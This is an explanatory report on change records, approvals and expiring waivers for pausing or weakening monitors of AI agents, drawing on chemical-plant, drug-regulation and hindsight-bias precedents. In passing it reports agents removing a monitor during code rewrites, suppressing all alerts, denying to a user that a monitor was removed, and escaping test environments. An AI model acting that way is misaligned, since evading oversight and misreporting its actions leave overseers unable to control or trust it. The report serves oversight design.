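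OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* gives a fuller list of fields. It says a typical change form may include the purpose of the change, the technical basis, safety considerations, effects on procedures and training, the duration if the change is temporary, and approvals. It also says that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent without a time limit. It expects employers to use their procedures to make sure that equipment returns to its original or designed condition afterwards.

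The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a valve for an identical one. An AI developer that copied this exemption unchanged could leave important gaps in monitoring out of its records. If an engineer replaces a failed monitoring server with an identical one, the equipment hasn't changed, but nothing monitored the agents while the server was down. OSHA's *MOC System Design*, a training text on management of change, addresses this problem for chemical plants by listing operation with safety systems out of service as a separate change. It also lists longer intervals between inspections. The AI equivalent would be running a safety evaluation every quarter instead of every month.

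The rule also suggests recording who was informed of the change and trained for it, which the invented record omits. Employers must inform and train the workers whose tasks a change affects before the process restarts. For a monitor, those workers would include the security team. If nobody had told them about the pause on 14 April, they might have taken six hours without an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong.

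### What to keep when an evaluation changes

A change record for an evaluation needs all of this and also enough material to compare results from before and after the change. Scores with the same name are often not comparable. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which LLaMA 65B scored either 63.7 or 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, depending on the software that ran the test. A developer that switched software between testing two models could mistake the effect of the switch for a gain or loss of about 15 points.

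At a minimum, the developer should keep six things from each side of the change:

- The version of the test and of the software that runs it, with a list of the tasks included. Without the list, nobody can recalculate the old score on the tasks that remain.
- The exact prompts and settings, including default values that nobody chose deliberately, since these can change when the software is updated.
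- The grader, meaning its code or, if a model does the grading, that model's version and instructions.
- The model checkpoint. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors use cryptographic checks to confirm that the model a developer tested is the one it deployed.
- The pass mark, and for an overall judgement the criteria and the model used for comparison.
- The raw transcripts, which show what the model was asked and everything it did in response.

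Software can collect much of this automatically. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for evaluations in which one model grades another, saves the exact command, the code version, the settings (including defaults), and a fingerprint of the sampled prompts. It also stores the number of items in each run. If that number doesn't match the number of graded answers, somebody interrupted the run or filtered its results.

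Many of these fields are empty in practice. Batzner and colleagues collected results in 31 reporting formats and found that the model's name was always present. Averaged across the formats, only 23% of results included the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and 27% identified the platform that ran the model. Making a field mandatory doesn't guarantee that the information will be recorded. The schema that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reproduces requires the version of the evaluation software but accepts "unknown", which is still better than a blank because it shows that the information is missing.

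The transcripts take up the most space and are the easiest to discard, but some problems are hidden by an average score and visible only in the transcripts. Batzner and colleagues found such problems when they reran fourteen tests from HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, on three models and compared each answer with the official records. On one test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another, the two runs had used different examples despite following the same procedure, because the order of rows in the data had changed.

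Transcripts also allow a developer to apply a new grader to old answers. OpenAI's internal grader for ExploitGym didn't check whether an agent had used the intended vulnerability, but a developer with the transcripts could add that check and rescore the earlier runs. If the tasks themselves have changed, the best way to compare results is to run the old and new versions on the same checkpoint, which is possible only if the developer has kept all three.

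A paused or skipped evaluation also needs an explicit entry. Abak describes an experimental add-on for evaluation results in which a test marked as not run can never become a pass, and missing evidence counts as "not measured". This prevents missing results from appearing as passes in a summary table.

### How much detail is enough

The invented record has fifteen fields. If a company demanded all of them for every brief restart, staff would soon fill them with copied text. Hospitals have already had this problem. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined how staff at two Saudi hospitals responded to software warnings about prescriptions. The software asked for a reason each time staff overrode a warning, and in two and a half years they overrode 4.2 million, 95% of the total.

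The most common choice, at 43%, was "Physician Approved Override", the medical counterpart of "maintenance, approved". In another 38% of cases, staff selected the option for giving no reason. They typed an explanation for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of what they typed was meaningless, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh".

A plausible reason can be just as unhelpful. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions in primary care, found that the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 44%, and that reviewers judged 158 of all the overrides, or 32%, inappropriate. The reason field can't show whether anyone did the monitoring. A compensating measure such as "staff will watch the agents manually" has the same weakness unless the record links to evidence that they did.

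A decision can be sound even when the recorded reason for it is poor. Two pharmacists checked 307 of the Saudi overrides against the patients' health records and judged 244 of them appropriate. Their use of the health records suggests that a short entry with good links can be more useful to a reviewer than a long explanation without them. The comparison with AI is limited because staff at these hospitals faced thousands of warnings a day, while a company may pause a major monitor only a few times a year. It applies better to small, frequent changes, such as adjustments to alarm thresholds.

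Longer records may not help reviewers. Janssen predicts that adding log entries without adding the missing types and relations will bring diminishing returns. Janssen has designed an experiment with expert panels to test the underlying criterion but has not yet reported results.

Software can keep forms short by filling in information it already has. In the invented record, it would fill in the monitor's version, its settings, the agents covered, the times and the program that made the change. People would write the reason, the alternatives, the risk and any dissent, preferably without default text to accept. They would also need to write these at the right time, which is a separate problem.

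A developer can also use a shorter form for minor changes. OSHA's guidance accepts a checklist reviewed by an authorised person when the impact is "minor and well understood", and suggests a hazard evaluation with approval from several departments for complex changes. An engineer in a hurry has an incentive to call a change minor, so a developer would do better to define "minor" in advance, using facts that software can check. For example, a two-minute restart with a second monitor still running could get the short form, but a pause that left 500 agents without their monitor would always need the full one.

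## Recording reasons when the decision is made

Software can record when a monitor stopped and who stopped it, but somebody has to write down why. People can easily put this off because the upgrade works just as well without it. Suppose that in the hypothetical six-hour pause, security manager B had approved the request with only a thumbs-up in a chat channel. In June, after the company finds that an agent deleted the research archive, an investigator asks B why the pause had seemed safe. By then, engineer D may have left, the chat service may have deleted the messages, and knowing the outcome may affect how B remembers the decision.

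B's answer in June could be honest and still wrong. It would also be easier to fake. Somebody who lies in April has to choose a false reason without knowing which will be useful later, but by June they can fit it to what the investigators have found.

### What knowing the outcome does to memory

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a classic 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students at Israeli universities. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about the result, while four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one.

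Students who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57% on average, compared with 34% among those who read no outcome. Across four events, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more its estimated probability rose. This matters here because reviewers often investigate incidents that nobody expected.

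Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students read, for example, that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who also read that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkas won rated it at 4.1.

The other two experiments resemble the positions of B and the investigator. Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known it. In the third experiment, students guessed how uninformed students elsewhere had answered, much as an investigator tries to imagine what B could have foreseen. Knowing an outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

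Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The open-science group FORRT also lists a failed replication by Pinto from 2024 in its entry on Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (1975). The two failed replications may not be independent evidence, since both examined depressive symptoms and reported their main result in nearly the same words.

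People can sometimes set the outcome aside. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome first gave it a probability of 59%. When the researchers then asked them to estimate it as if they didn't yet know the outcome, they gave 49%, about what one would expect from people who didn't know.

The evidence that people misremember their own earlier judgements is more consistent and more relevant to change records. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 participants recalled how confident they had been before a task, and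 their memories had shifted towards how well they actually did. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found the same shift in remembered expectations, even though its participants rated the outcomes as less foreseeable afterwards than before.

These studies did not involve engineers approving changes to monitors, and the shifts are moderate. But telling investigators to beware of hindsight is unlikely to help. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might. A reason written in April gives investigators something to reconstruct from. It would be even more useful if B had included a number, such as a 2% chance that an agent would delete something important during the pause, because B could easily come to remember a vague worry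 as a serious one.

### ALCOA and the American rule on electronic records

Drug regulators have turned this idea into detailed requirements. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, asks for data that are "attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate", or ALCOA for short. The guidance isn't binding, but it interprets regulations that are, including ones that require drug makers to document certain activities "at the time of performance". None of this binds AI developers. For the reason behind a paused monitor, the five principles would mean roughly the following:

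| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Attributable | B approves from a personal account, not one that the whole team shares |
| Legible | Someone outside the team can still open and understand the entry years later |
| Contemporaneous | B saves the reason before the monitor stops |
| Original | The company keeps the message in which B agreed, as well as any summary of it |
| Accurate | The stated facts match the request, the test results and the system logs |

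The FDA guidance does not allow laboratory staff to write data on scrap paper, copy them into the official notebook and throw the paper away. The equivalent for an AI developer would be using a chat that deletes its messages to agree on a pause, then filling in the form later. To remove the temptation to keep informal notes, the MHRA advises companies to put records where the work happens, give staff enough time to complete them, and provide synchronised clocks.

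Some of the FDA's advice would apply directly to safety evaluations. The agency says laboratories should record, investigate and justify aborted test runs. To exclude a result, they need to document a scientific justification and keep the original result in the record. An AI developer that followed this advice couldn't stop an evaluation halfway through, restart it with a different prompt, and keep only the second score.

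Companies that keep electronic records under FDA regulations are subject to 21 CFR 11.10(e). The rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails to independently record the date and time" of actions that create, modify or delete a record. It adds: "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." If B wrote "routine upgrade" in April and changed it to "urgent upgrade" in June, an inspector would need to be able to read both versions and see when B made the change. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record.

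That paragraph doesn't require a reason for the change, but the July 2025 draft of PIC/S's *Annex 11*, a European rule on computer systems in drug manufacturing, does. Under the draft, software should prompt users for a reason whenever they change a value, and the audit trail should be recorded "at the time of events, not at the end of a process". Staff who acknowledge a critical alarm should also add a comment explaining why. Such a rule would have captured the on-call staff's reasons for letting the run continue after OpenAI's alert of 27 June. The draft may still change. According to Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, its drafters had sorted about 2,900 comments by April 2026 but had not yet reviewed them in detail.

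A developer can record its reasons when it makes a decision without writing a finished report then. For some information, a clause in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers wait to compile documentation until a regulator asks for it. A developer that waited could still meet the ALCOA standard if it compiled dated, original records.

### Entries made late

Staff sometimes can't write a full record when they make a decision. If they are disconnecting a compromised server, for example, they shouldn't stop to list the alternatives they rejected. The MHRA's rule on scribes is a useful precedent. When an operator in a sterile area could contaminate the product by stopping to write, a second person can record each step as it happens. The record names both people, and the operator countersigns afterwards if possible. The company must specify in advance which activities this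 covers.

An AI developer could require a short entry at once, from whoever is free to write it, and a full entry by a deadline. In this invented example, engineer F disconnects a server and G acts as scribe:

- **Short entry, written at 02:14:** "02:10, F disconnected server 12, suspected intruder. G writing for F."
- **Full entry, marked late, written at 16:30:** "At 02:10 F disconnected server 12 because it was sending data to an unknown address. F did not know that the agent monitor ran on this server. H noticed at 09:05 that the monitor had stopped and restarted it on server 15 at 09:40. Nothing monitored 40 agents for seven and a half hours."

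The full entry needs the time of the event and the time of writing. Software should set the time of writing so that nobody can backdate it, and a reviewer can check the time of the event against the server's log. The full entry should be added to the record without replacing the short one. It should also separate what people knew at the time from what they learned later. If it recorded only that F had disconnected the server and stopped the monitor, a reader might conclude that F had knowingly left 40 agents unmonitored.

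A deadline of 24 hours from the event seems reasonable, although there is no evidence for that exact figure. If the deadline ran from the end of the emergency, the company could postpone the record by deciding that the emergency was still going on. The system should accept late entries and show how late they are, since refusing them would only lose information.

### What a trusted timestamp shows

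A time set by the company's own software is only as reliable as the company's control of its clock. An administrator who can set the clock back can write a reason in June and date it April. PIC/S's draft would make any change to the system time create an entry in the audit trail, but that entry would still be on the company's system. A trusted timestamp gets the time from an outside service. The usual method, an internet standard from 2001 called RFC 3161, works like this:

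1. The company's software computes a digital fingerprint of the record, a short string that would be different if anyone changed a single character.
2. It sends the fingerprint to the timestamping service, which never receives the text.
3. The service adds the time from its own clock, signs the fingerprint and the time together, and returns the result.
4. A reviewer later recomputes the fingerprint from the text and checks the service's signature. If both match, that exact text existed by the signed time.

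Suppose B's reason has a timestamp from 16:20 on 13 April. The agent deleted the archive at 11:20 the next day, so nobody can have invented the reason to explain the deletion. But the timestamp doesn't show that B wrote the text, believed it or had checked the facts, and B could have copied it from last year's form. For F's late entry, a timestamp would confirm that the text existed by 16:30 but wouldn't show what happened at 02:10.

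A dishonest company could also timestamp five different reasons in April and produce the most convenient one in June, and that one would pass every check. To prevent this, the company would have to put every record into a single numbered series, so that a reviewer could ask for the other four. The method also depends on the timestamping service keeping its signing key secure and not colluding with the company. Using two unrelated services reduces that risk.

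### Reasons written by AI agents

Software can block an AI agent's oversight change until the agent has written down the reason for it. Unlike the hospital staff who typed "Gjgfh", the agent will probably write a fluent explanation every time, so a worthless reason will be harder to spot.

The nearest official position is in the Logging Reference Architecture, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released in August 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA treats AI outputs as derived data, not as authoritative records of events. CISA wants agencies to "preserve the relationship between the original record and the derived output", and to keep enough information for someone to review, reproduce and challenge the result. It also wants people to review actions that have material operational, legal or privacy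 consequences.

CISA wrote this architecture to help federal agencies meet the requirements of OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office. CISA encourages other organisations to use the architecture as a benchmark, but it does not bind AI developers as such. It covers AI tools that help analysts detect and investigate attacks, not agents that explain their own actions. The principle seems to apply more strongly to those agents, because an agent's account of its own conduct is less independent than a summary by an uninvolved tool. For example, when the user asked, one of OpenAI's agents denied having removed a monitor.

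A reviewer should therefore treat an agent's reason as a set of claims to check. Suppose an agent writes, "I paused the monitor from 10:02 to 10:09 because it was blocking the deployment. Engineer C approved this. No other agents were affected." The reviewer can check the times in the monitor's log, whether C agreed and to what in the approval system, whether the monitor covered other agents in a list of active sessions, and whether it was blocking anything in the deployment log. But none of these records can establish why the agent paused the monitor. The agent's written reasoning from before the pause is better evidence of that than a later explanation, but it is still a model's output and may leave out what influenced the decision.

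Ten voluntary practices that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026 include a similar check. According to National Law Review's summary, they call for people to verify the key facts of an incident and for models from outside the original model's family to cross-check them, presumably because related models may miss the same things. They also call for developers to keep records of rejected actions and tool calls, which could show that an agent had tried to disable the monitor before anyone approved a pause.

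Asking the agent months later is less useful than asking a former employee. A new session of the same model would have no memory of the decision, only what the developer gave it to read, so its answer would be another reconstruction. The record therefore has to include the agent's original output, its model version and its instructions. The same applies when a person asks an AI model to draft their reason. If B approved a pause with an explanation written by an assistant, the record should include that fact, since the text may contain considerations that B never thought about.

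### Candour and legal exposure

The most serious objection to recording reasons is that honest ones can be used against the people who write them. D's warning that nobody would be checking changes to test systems would be very useful to someone suing the company over a deleted archive. A lawyer who foresaw this might advise staff to write as little as possible, and the trail would fill with entries like "maintenance, approved". Hindsight makes the danger worse, because a judge or juror who knows about the deletion may read B's 2% estimate as proof that B ignored an obvious risk.

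Official guidance can add to the legal exposure. The October practices call for developers to document their decision to resume work after an incident and the remaining risk they accepted, which creates written evidence that they knew about the risk. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, even though they are voluntary. It notes that they don't mention legal privilege and recommends conducting investigations and after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate.

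Privilege can protect those later analyses, but it suits change records poorly. In the United States it covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that it does not cover the underlying facts. If a company sent every change record to a lawyer, a court might reject its claim of privilege. If the court accepted the claim, the company could withhold the records from the outside reviewers who need them.

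It would be better to keep the facts and the legal advice apart. The change record would contain what B knew, the expected risk and the reason for accepting it. A lawyer's opinion on whether the company might be liable would go in a separate file, and the change record would mention only that B had asked for advice. A 2005 American statute on patient safety makes a similar division. It protects analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, but not the patient's original medical record.

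Protected reporting goes further by limiting what a regulator can do with a report. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Similar protection could encourage engineers to admit switching off a monitor by mistake. It would be harder to justify for a manager who deliberately reduced monitoring to save money, and it wouldn't stop private lawsuits unless a statute barred them.

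Penalties for missing records can also discourage people from leaving their reasons unrecorded. American courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it should have preserved for a lawsuit, but this doesn't help when nobody wrote the reason down. Drug regulation requires manufacturers to create the record. Under the statute that the FDA quotes, a drug counts as adulterated if its manufacture didn't follow good practice, which includes record-keeping. Failures of data integrity have led to warning letters and import alerts. An AI developer could adopt a milder internal version by treating any pause without a recorded reason as unapproved.

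A penalty can make B write something but can't make it candid. B does have some reason to be candid, though. If B writes only "maintenance", people who know about the deletion will tend to assume that the danger was obvious. Fischhoff writes that to an observer with hindsight, the decision-maker's "misfortune appears to have been incompetence, folly, or worse". A record of the 2% estimate, the blocked internet access and the urgent security fix would give B a defence. People whose decisions were unreasonable when they made them would have no such defence, so they will still prefer to write as little as they can.

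## Who may approve a change and how the approval is enforced

Recording a reason before stopping a monitor is of limited use if anyone can stop it without recording one. In the hypothetical six-hour pause, engineer A made the request, security manager B approved it, and engineer C started the deployment program. Unless that program checks for B's approval, C could run it at any time.

### From request to closure

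With an approval procedure, the pause would go through eight steps:

1. On 10 April A asks to pause the agent monitor from 09:00 to 15:00 on 14 April.
2. Someone who knows the monitor works out what 500 agents could do while nothing is watching them. If the reason for a pause is false alarms, this person first checks that the alarms really are false.
3. On 13 April B approves this change for this period only.
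4. The company blocks the agents' internet access, puts two reviewers in place, and tests the block.
5. C starts the deployment program, which stops the monitor.
6. At 15:00 the permission ends, whether or not the upgrade has worked. If version 4.3 isn't ready, version 4.2 comes back.
7. Engineer E plants a violation and confirms that it alerts the security team. Only then does the company lift the temporary restrictions.
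8. B closes the change on 15 April, once version 4.3 has read the saved logs.

If the company restored internet access before E's test and version 4.3 was receiving no data, 500 agents would have full access and no monitor.

The approver should not gain from the change. The Next Web reports that OpenAI accepted a 20% computing overhead for new safety monitoring. At that rate, a research team that turned off its monitor could do up to a fifth more work on the same computers, so its manager would be a poor choice to approve that change.

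The approver also has to understand the safeguard. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, a list of accidents published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, links an accident at the sterilisation company Sterigenics to an insufficiently trained approver and a lack of compensating measures. In the invented example, A says there isn't enough computing power to run both versions of the monitor at once. A well-informed B would question this. If each version adds 20% to the computing power the agents use, stopping just over 70 of the 500 agents would free enough to run both, and the rest could work without a coverage gap.

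### Making the approval a condition of the change

The deployment system can enforce the procedure with a short rule:

```
to pause or weaken a monitor:
    find the approval named in the request
    refuse if there is none, or if someone has revoked it
    refuse if the current time is outside its start and end
    refuse if the monitor, agents or change differ from those approved
    refuse if the approver is the requester
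    refuse if the approver is not a person with authority for this change
    refuse if any compensating measure is not working
    refuse if the change record cannot be saved
    set a timer to restore the monitor at the approved end
    make the change
```

The system sets the restore timer before it stops the monitor. If it crashes between these last two steps, the timer will at worst restore a monitor that was never stopped. Turning a monitor back on needs no approval.

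Because the change must match the approved one, an agent with permission to redirect monitoring results, as in one of OpenAI's October cases, would need separate approval to suppress alerts. But the rule only works on changes that go through the deployment system. In the other October case, an agent removed a monitor while rewriting a program, so the check would have to be somewhere the agent wasn't editing.

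OpenAI has since built a check of this kind into Control Room, a central system announced in November 2026 that tracks research jobs and can stop them (OpenAI, *Control Room*). *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the job is safe enough. The job gets an identifier from Control Room and sends it with each request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If someone has ended the job, the engine produces no more output for it. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the engine briefly stores Control Room's earlier answers.

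OpenAI put the check in the engine because many teams write research code and change it often. An agent that rewrites its own program would not remove a check in the engine. An approved safety case doesn't prove that the monitor it relies on is still running, so a stricter engine would also require a recent signal that the monitor was receiving data from that job. An engine not connected to Control Room would skip the check. The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says that OpenAI constantly looks for models running outside the system.

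If A could write the approval, it would show only that A wanted the pause. The same would be true if A's AI agent could write it, because the agent gets its authority from A. Tallam proposes that an agent should always have less authority than whoever delegated the work to it. When a task passes through several agents, the last one may do only what everyone in the chain may do. Under this rule, no agent working for A could approve a pause, because A can't.

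That principle doesn't cover an agent working for B, who does have the authority. B could delegate that authority, perhaps without meaning to, by leaving an agent running in a logged-in session. The company therefore needs a separate rule that approvals come from a person, enforced with something an agent can't operate, such as a physical security key. An agent could still draft the request, and an automated reviewer could be allowed to refuse one.

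The deployment program needs protection too, because it has the authority to stop any monitor. Tallam discusses the "confused deputy", a program that a less privileged caller induces to misuse its authority. If an agent tells the deployment program that B has agreed, the program should look up B's approval and ignore the agent's statement. Under this rule, it wouldn't have mattered how OpenAI's agents interpreted "as appropriate" in October.

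Anyone who can edit the rule can get around it. Editing it should therefore count as an oversight change itself, with two approvers.

### Waivers that expire

A waiver that expires automatically doesn't depend on anyone remembering to cancel it. CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, a guide for chemical plants, recommends a timer that returns a safety interlock to full operation after a set period. The equivalent for an AI monitor would be a muted alert that turns back on after a set time.

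Renewals can defeat the time limit. Suppose the upgrade goes wrong and A asks for six more hours at 15:00, again at 21:00, and every six hours after that. B may approve pauses of up to eight hours, so each renewal is valid. After 30 days, B would have given 120 consecutive permissions, and the monitor would have been off for 720 hours without anyone breaking a rule.

Reviewing each request separately doesn't help much if B usually agrees. If B has a 1 in 20 chance of refusing each renewal, the pause will last an average of 20 six-hour periods, or five days. With a 1 in 100 chance, it will last an average of 25 days. Separate pauses can also add up. A six-hour pause every working day covers only 18% of the week, but it could cover three-quarters of each eight-hour working day.

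To prevent this, the company could limit total hours as well as the length of each pause. For example, B might approve up to 12 hours of pauses for one monitor in any 30 days. Further pauses would need approval from a more senior person who hadn't approved the earlier ones. After 48 hours, the company would have to treat the monitor as removed and decide whether the agents may run without it.

### Emergency access

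Sometimes waiting for B would do more harm than the pause. In another invented case, a faulty monitor blocks every software change at 02:00 while engineer F is trying to repair a server under attack. F can use an emergency credential to pause the monitor without waiting for approval. The system limits the pause to one hour, cuts the agents' access to production systems, and immediately alerts the security team and a manager outside F's team. F writes a short entry, and someone else reviews the decision within 24 hours. If nobody does, the case goes to the head of security.

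Reviewers should judge whether F's decision was reasonable given what F knew at 02:00, and check how often people use this route. One emergency pause in three months is plausible, but 20 in a month would suggest that ordinary approval is too slow or that staff are avoiding it. Gomez and colleagues include override controls among the things internal auditors could examine.

F shouldn't need an emergency credential to stop the agents. An unnecessary stop may waste some hours of work, but it doesn't leave the agents running unmonitored.

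### Bypassed safety systems in process plants

Oil, gas and chemical plants have a similar problem with their safety instrumented systems, which use sensors and a controller to shut down part of the plant if, for example, the pressure gets too high. Staff sometimes need to bypass these systems to test a sensor or start the plant. The international standard IEC 61511 sets conditions for these bypasses, but it is only a precedent for AI developers.

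Schneider Electric, which sells such systems, reproduces the central clause. It allows a plant to keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazards analysis shows that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Operators must also know how long the bypass may last and what to do before removing it.

*Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, describes what its inspectors expect offshore and cites IEC 61511 as the standard. Bypassing a safety-critical instrument should need more senior approval than bypassing an ordinary one, and a longer bypass should need more assessment. The company should assess the combined risk of simultaneous bypasses, tell each new shift which ones are active, and audit bypasses regularly. Inspectors look for emergency-shutdown bypasses that last more than one shift, and for technicians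 who apply bypasses from remote panels without the control room's knowledge.

The control room operator should know about every active bypass and be able to explain how the plant could still shut down safely. An AI developer could similarly ask its on-call engineer which monitors are off and what would stop a misbehaving agent.

The HSE also distinguishes between bypassing one sensor and bypassing the logic or valve that several sensors rely on, and the second needs special attention. The same distinction applies to AI monitors, because muting one detector leaves the others working, while suppressing all alerts, as an OpenAI agent did in October, prevents any detector from prompting a quick response.

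A permit, the written authorisation for such work, can become outdated while it is still valid. CCPS says that bypass permits lasting many hours need re-evaluation because conditions may have changed and the compensating measures may no longer be adequate. For AI agents, a new model version or a new tool during the pause would be a good reason to reassess the permit.

Most of the evidence on how well these practices work comes from failures. The AIChE list attributes the 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience in West Virginia to a systematic failure of bypass management. It also includes the fire at Britain's Buncefield fuel depot, where staff had accidentally bypassed an interlock because training and procedures hadn't kept up when the device was changed. Offshore Engineer (2018), a trade magazine, reports that larger oil and gas releases tend to involve lapses in following procedures, returning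 equipment to service, and controlling overrides and permits.

More recent findings concern isolation, the related practice of cutting equipment off from hazards before maintenance. An HSE inspector quoted in JOIFF's *HSE* says that most British operators have suitable written procedures, and that the problem is "the failure to follow procedures in practice". HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) adds that electronic systems encourage staff to copy and paste risk assessments, which can then miss the actual hazards. Some companies also choose the type of isolation with tools that specify less protection than HSE's guidance requires.

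None of this evidence compares plants that use permits and time limits with plants that don't, so it can't show how many accidents the practice prevents. It does suggest which parts software could improve. A system that refuses expired approvals would make it much harder to act on one. It wouldn't help with a pasted risk assessment, and if somebody set the standard too low, it would enforce that standard. It also wouldn't give B more time to think. CCPS warns that pressure to issue permits can lead approvers to adopt a "seems OK to proceed" mindset, which it associates with more frequent breakdowns in the process.

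### What the AI system does while its monitor is down

Once a monitor is off, the developer can let the agents keep running, reduce their access, or stop them. The October practices from NIST and two other US agencies also address monitor outages and restarts.

Letting the agents run has no immediate downside, and the company can check the saved logs later, which may be enough for harm that develops slowly. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, its current monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their test environment and more than 30 hours before the breach. In the hypothetical pause, version 4.3 would finish checking the saved logs by noon the next day, 27 hours after the pause began. If agents escaped at 09:00 and moved as fast as in the Hugging Face incident, the company would have only a few hours to stop them. Checking the logs later would not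 prevent an agent from deleting an archive, which could take seconds.

Reducing the agents' access allows some work to continue. They might be able to read files and write code but not reach the internet, delete data or change production systems. This approach depends on the restrictions working, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the Hugging Face incident showed why the company shouldn't rely on such containment alone.

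Human review is also a limited substitute. Under industry guidance cited by the HSE, one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for a plant operator over the long term, and more than one a minute is probably unacceptable. If reviewing a code change takes as much attention as handling an alarm, two reviewers working at the acceptable rate could check 72 changes in six hours. With 500 agents working, many changes would have to wait. The same guidance advises against assuming that a safety function requiring human action will fail less than once in 100 times.

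Stopping the agents gives the most protection but also disrupts the most work. In the example, the company would lose 3,000 agent-hours, and the urgent security fix would be late. An abrupt stop can also cause damage, for instance if an agent is halfway through moving a database, so agents need a safe point to stop. OpenAI describes a monitor that can pause a single session and alert the user. If a second monitor of this kind were still running, the company could stop only the sessions that needed attention.

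When Control Room fails, the engine denies all requests until the service recovers. According to The Insider, this already applied to research on frontier models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. An agent therefore can't escape control by switching off Control Room, but a fault in this one service can halt all the research. That would give staff a strong reason to keep the service reliable, and some reason to find ways around it.

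The choice is harder when only part of a monitor fails. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layered monitoring, in which classifiers that need little compute first examine a model's internal activity. A reviewing model then reads the cases they flag, plus a random 5% of the traffic they don't. If the classifiers failed and flagged nothing, the reviewing model would still run but would receive only that 5%. The developer could send it all the traffic, which would take much more compute, or treat the failure as an outage and restrict the agents.

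For the invented company, reduced access is probably the best default during a short planned pause. Stopping the agents makes more sense if they can do serious damage quickly, or if nobody can confirm that the restrictions work. Full access would be reasonable only when another monitor covers the same agents.

### Grading changes by risk

An obvious objection is that approvals will delay urgent fixes and slow down research. They would if every restart needed a manager, so the procedure should depend on the risk. The limits here are illustrative:

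| Grade | Example | Who approves | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Restart a monitor while a second one covers the same agents | B, once in advance; software checks the conditions each time | Five minutes |
| Moderate | Raise the alarm threshold for one type of low-severity alert | A trained colleague outside the requesting team | One week, then a review |
| Serious | Pause the only monitor of 500 coding agents | B, for each pause | Eight hours |
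| Critical | Run a hacking evaluation without a monitor on the model's reasoning | The head of safety and a senior manager outside research | One named series of runs |

Suppose a company makes 100 changes a month: 80 minor, 15 moderate, 4 serious and 1 critical. If approval takes no time for a minor change, an hour for a moderate one, a day for a serious one and three days for a critical one, the total waiting time is 183 hours. If every change took a day to approve, it would be 2,400 hours. The automatic check adds almost nothing, since the engine Tallam tested made each decision in less than ten millionths of a second.

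Software has to check a change's grade both when someone requests the change and when it happens. Two engineers could each plan a restart that counts as minor because the other's monitor will still be running. If both monitors restart at 10:00, nothing covers the agents. Splitting a large change into several small ones creates a similar problem, which is one reason to assess active pauses together.

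For research, one approval can cover a series of runs with the same settings. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A researcher would then need a new approval only for changes the documentation doesn't cover.

Some delay will remain, and it can be substantial. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases, and it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. After the internet-access incident of 20 September, it paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October. These delays involved much larger decisions than a monitor upgrade, so they are weak evidence of how much delay a graded procedure would cause.

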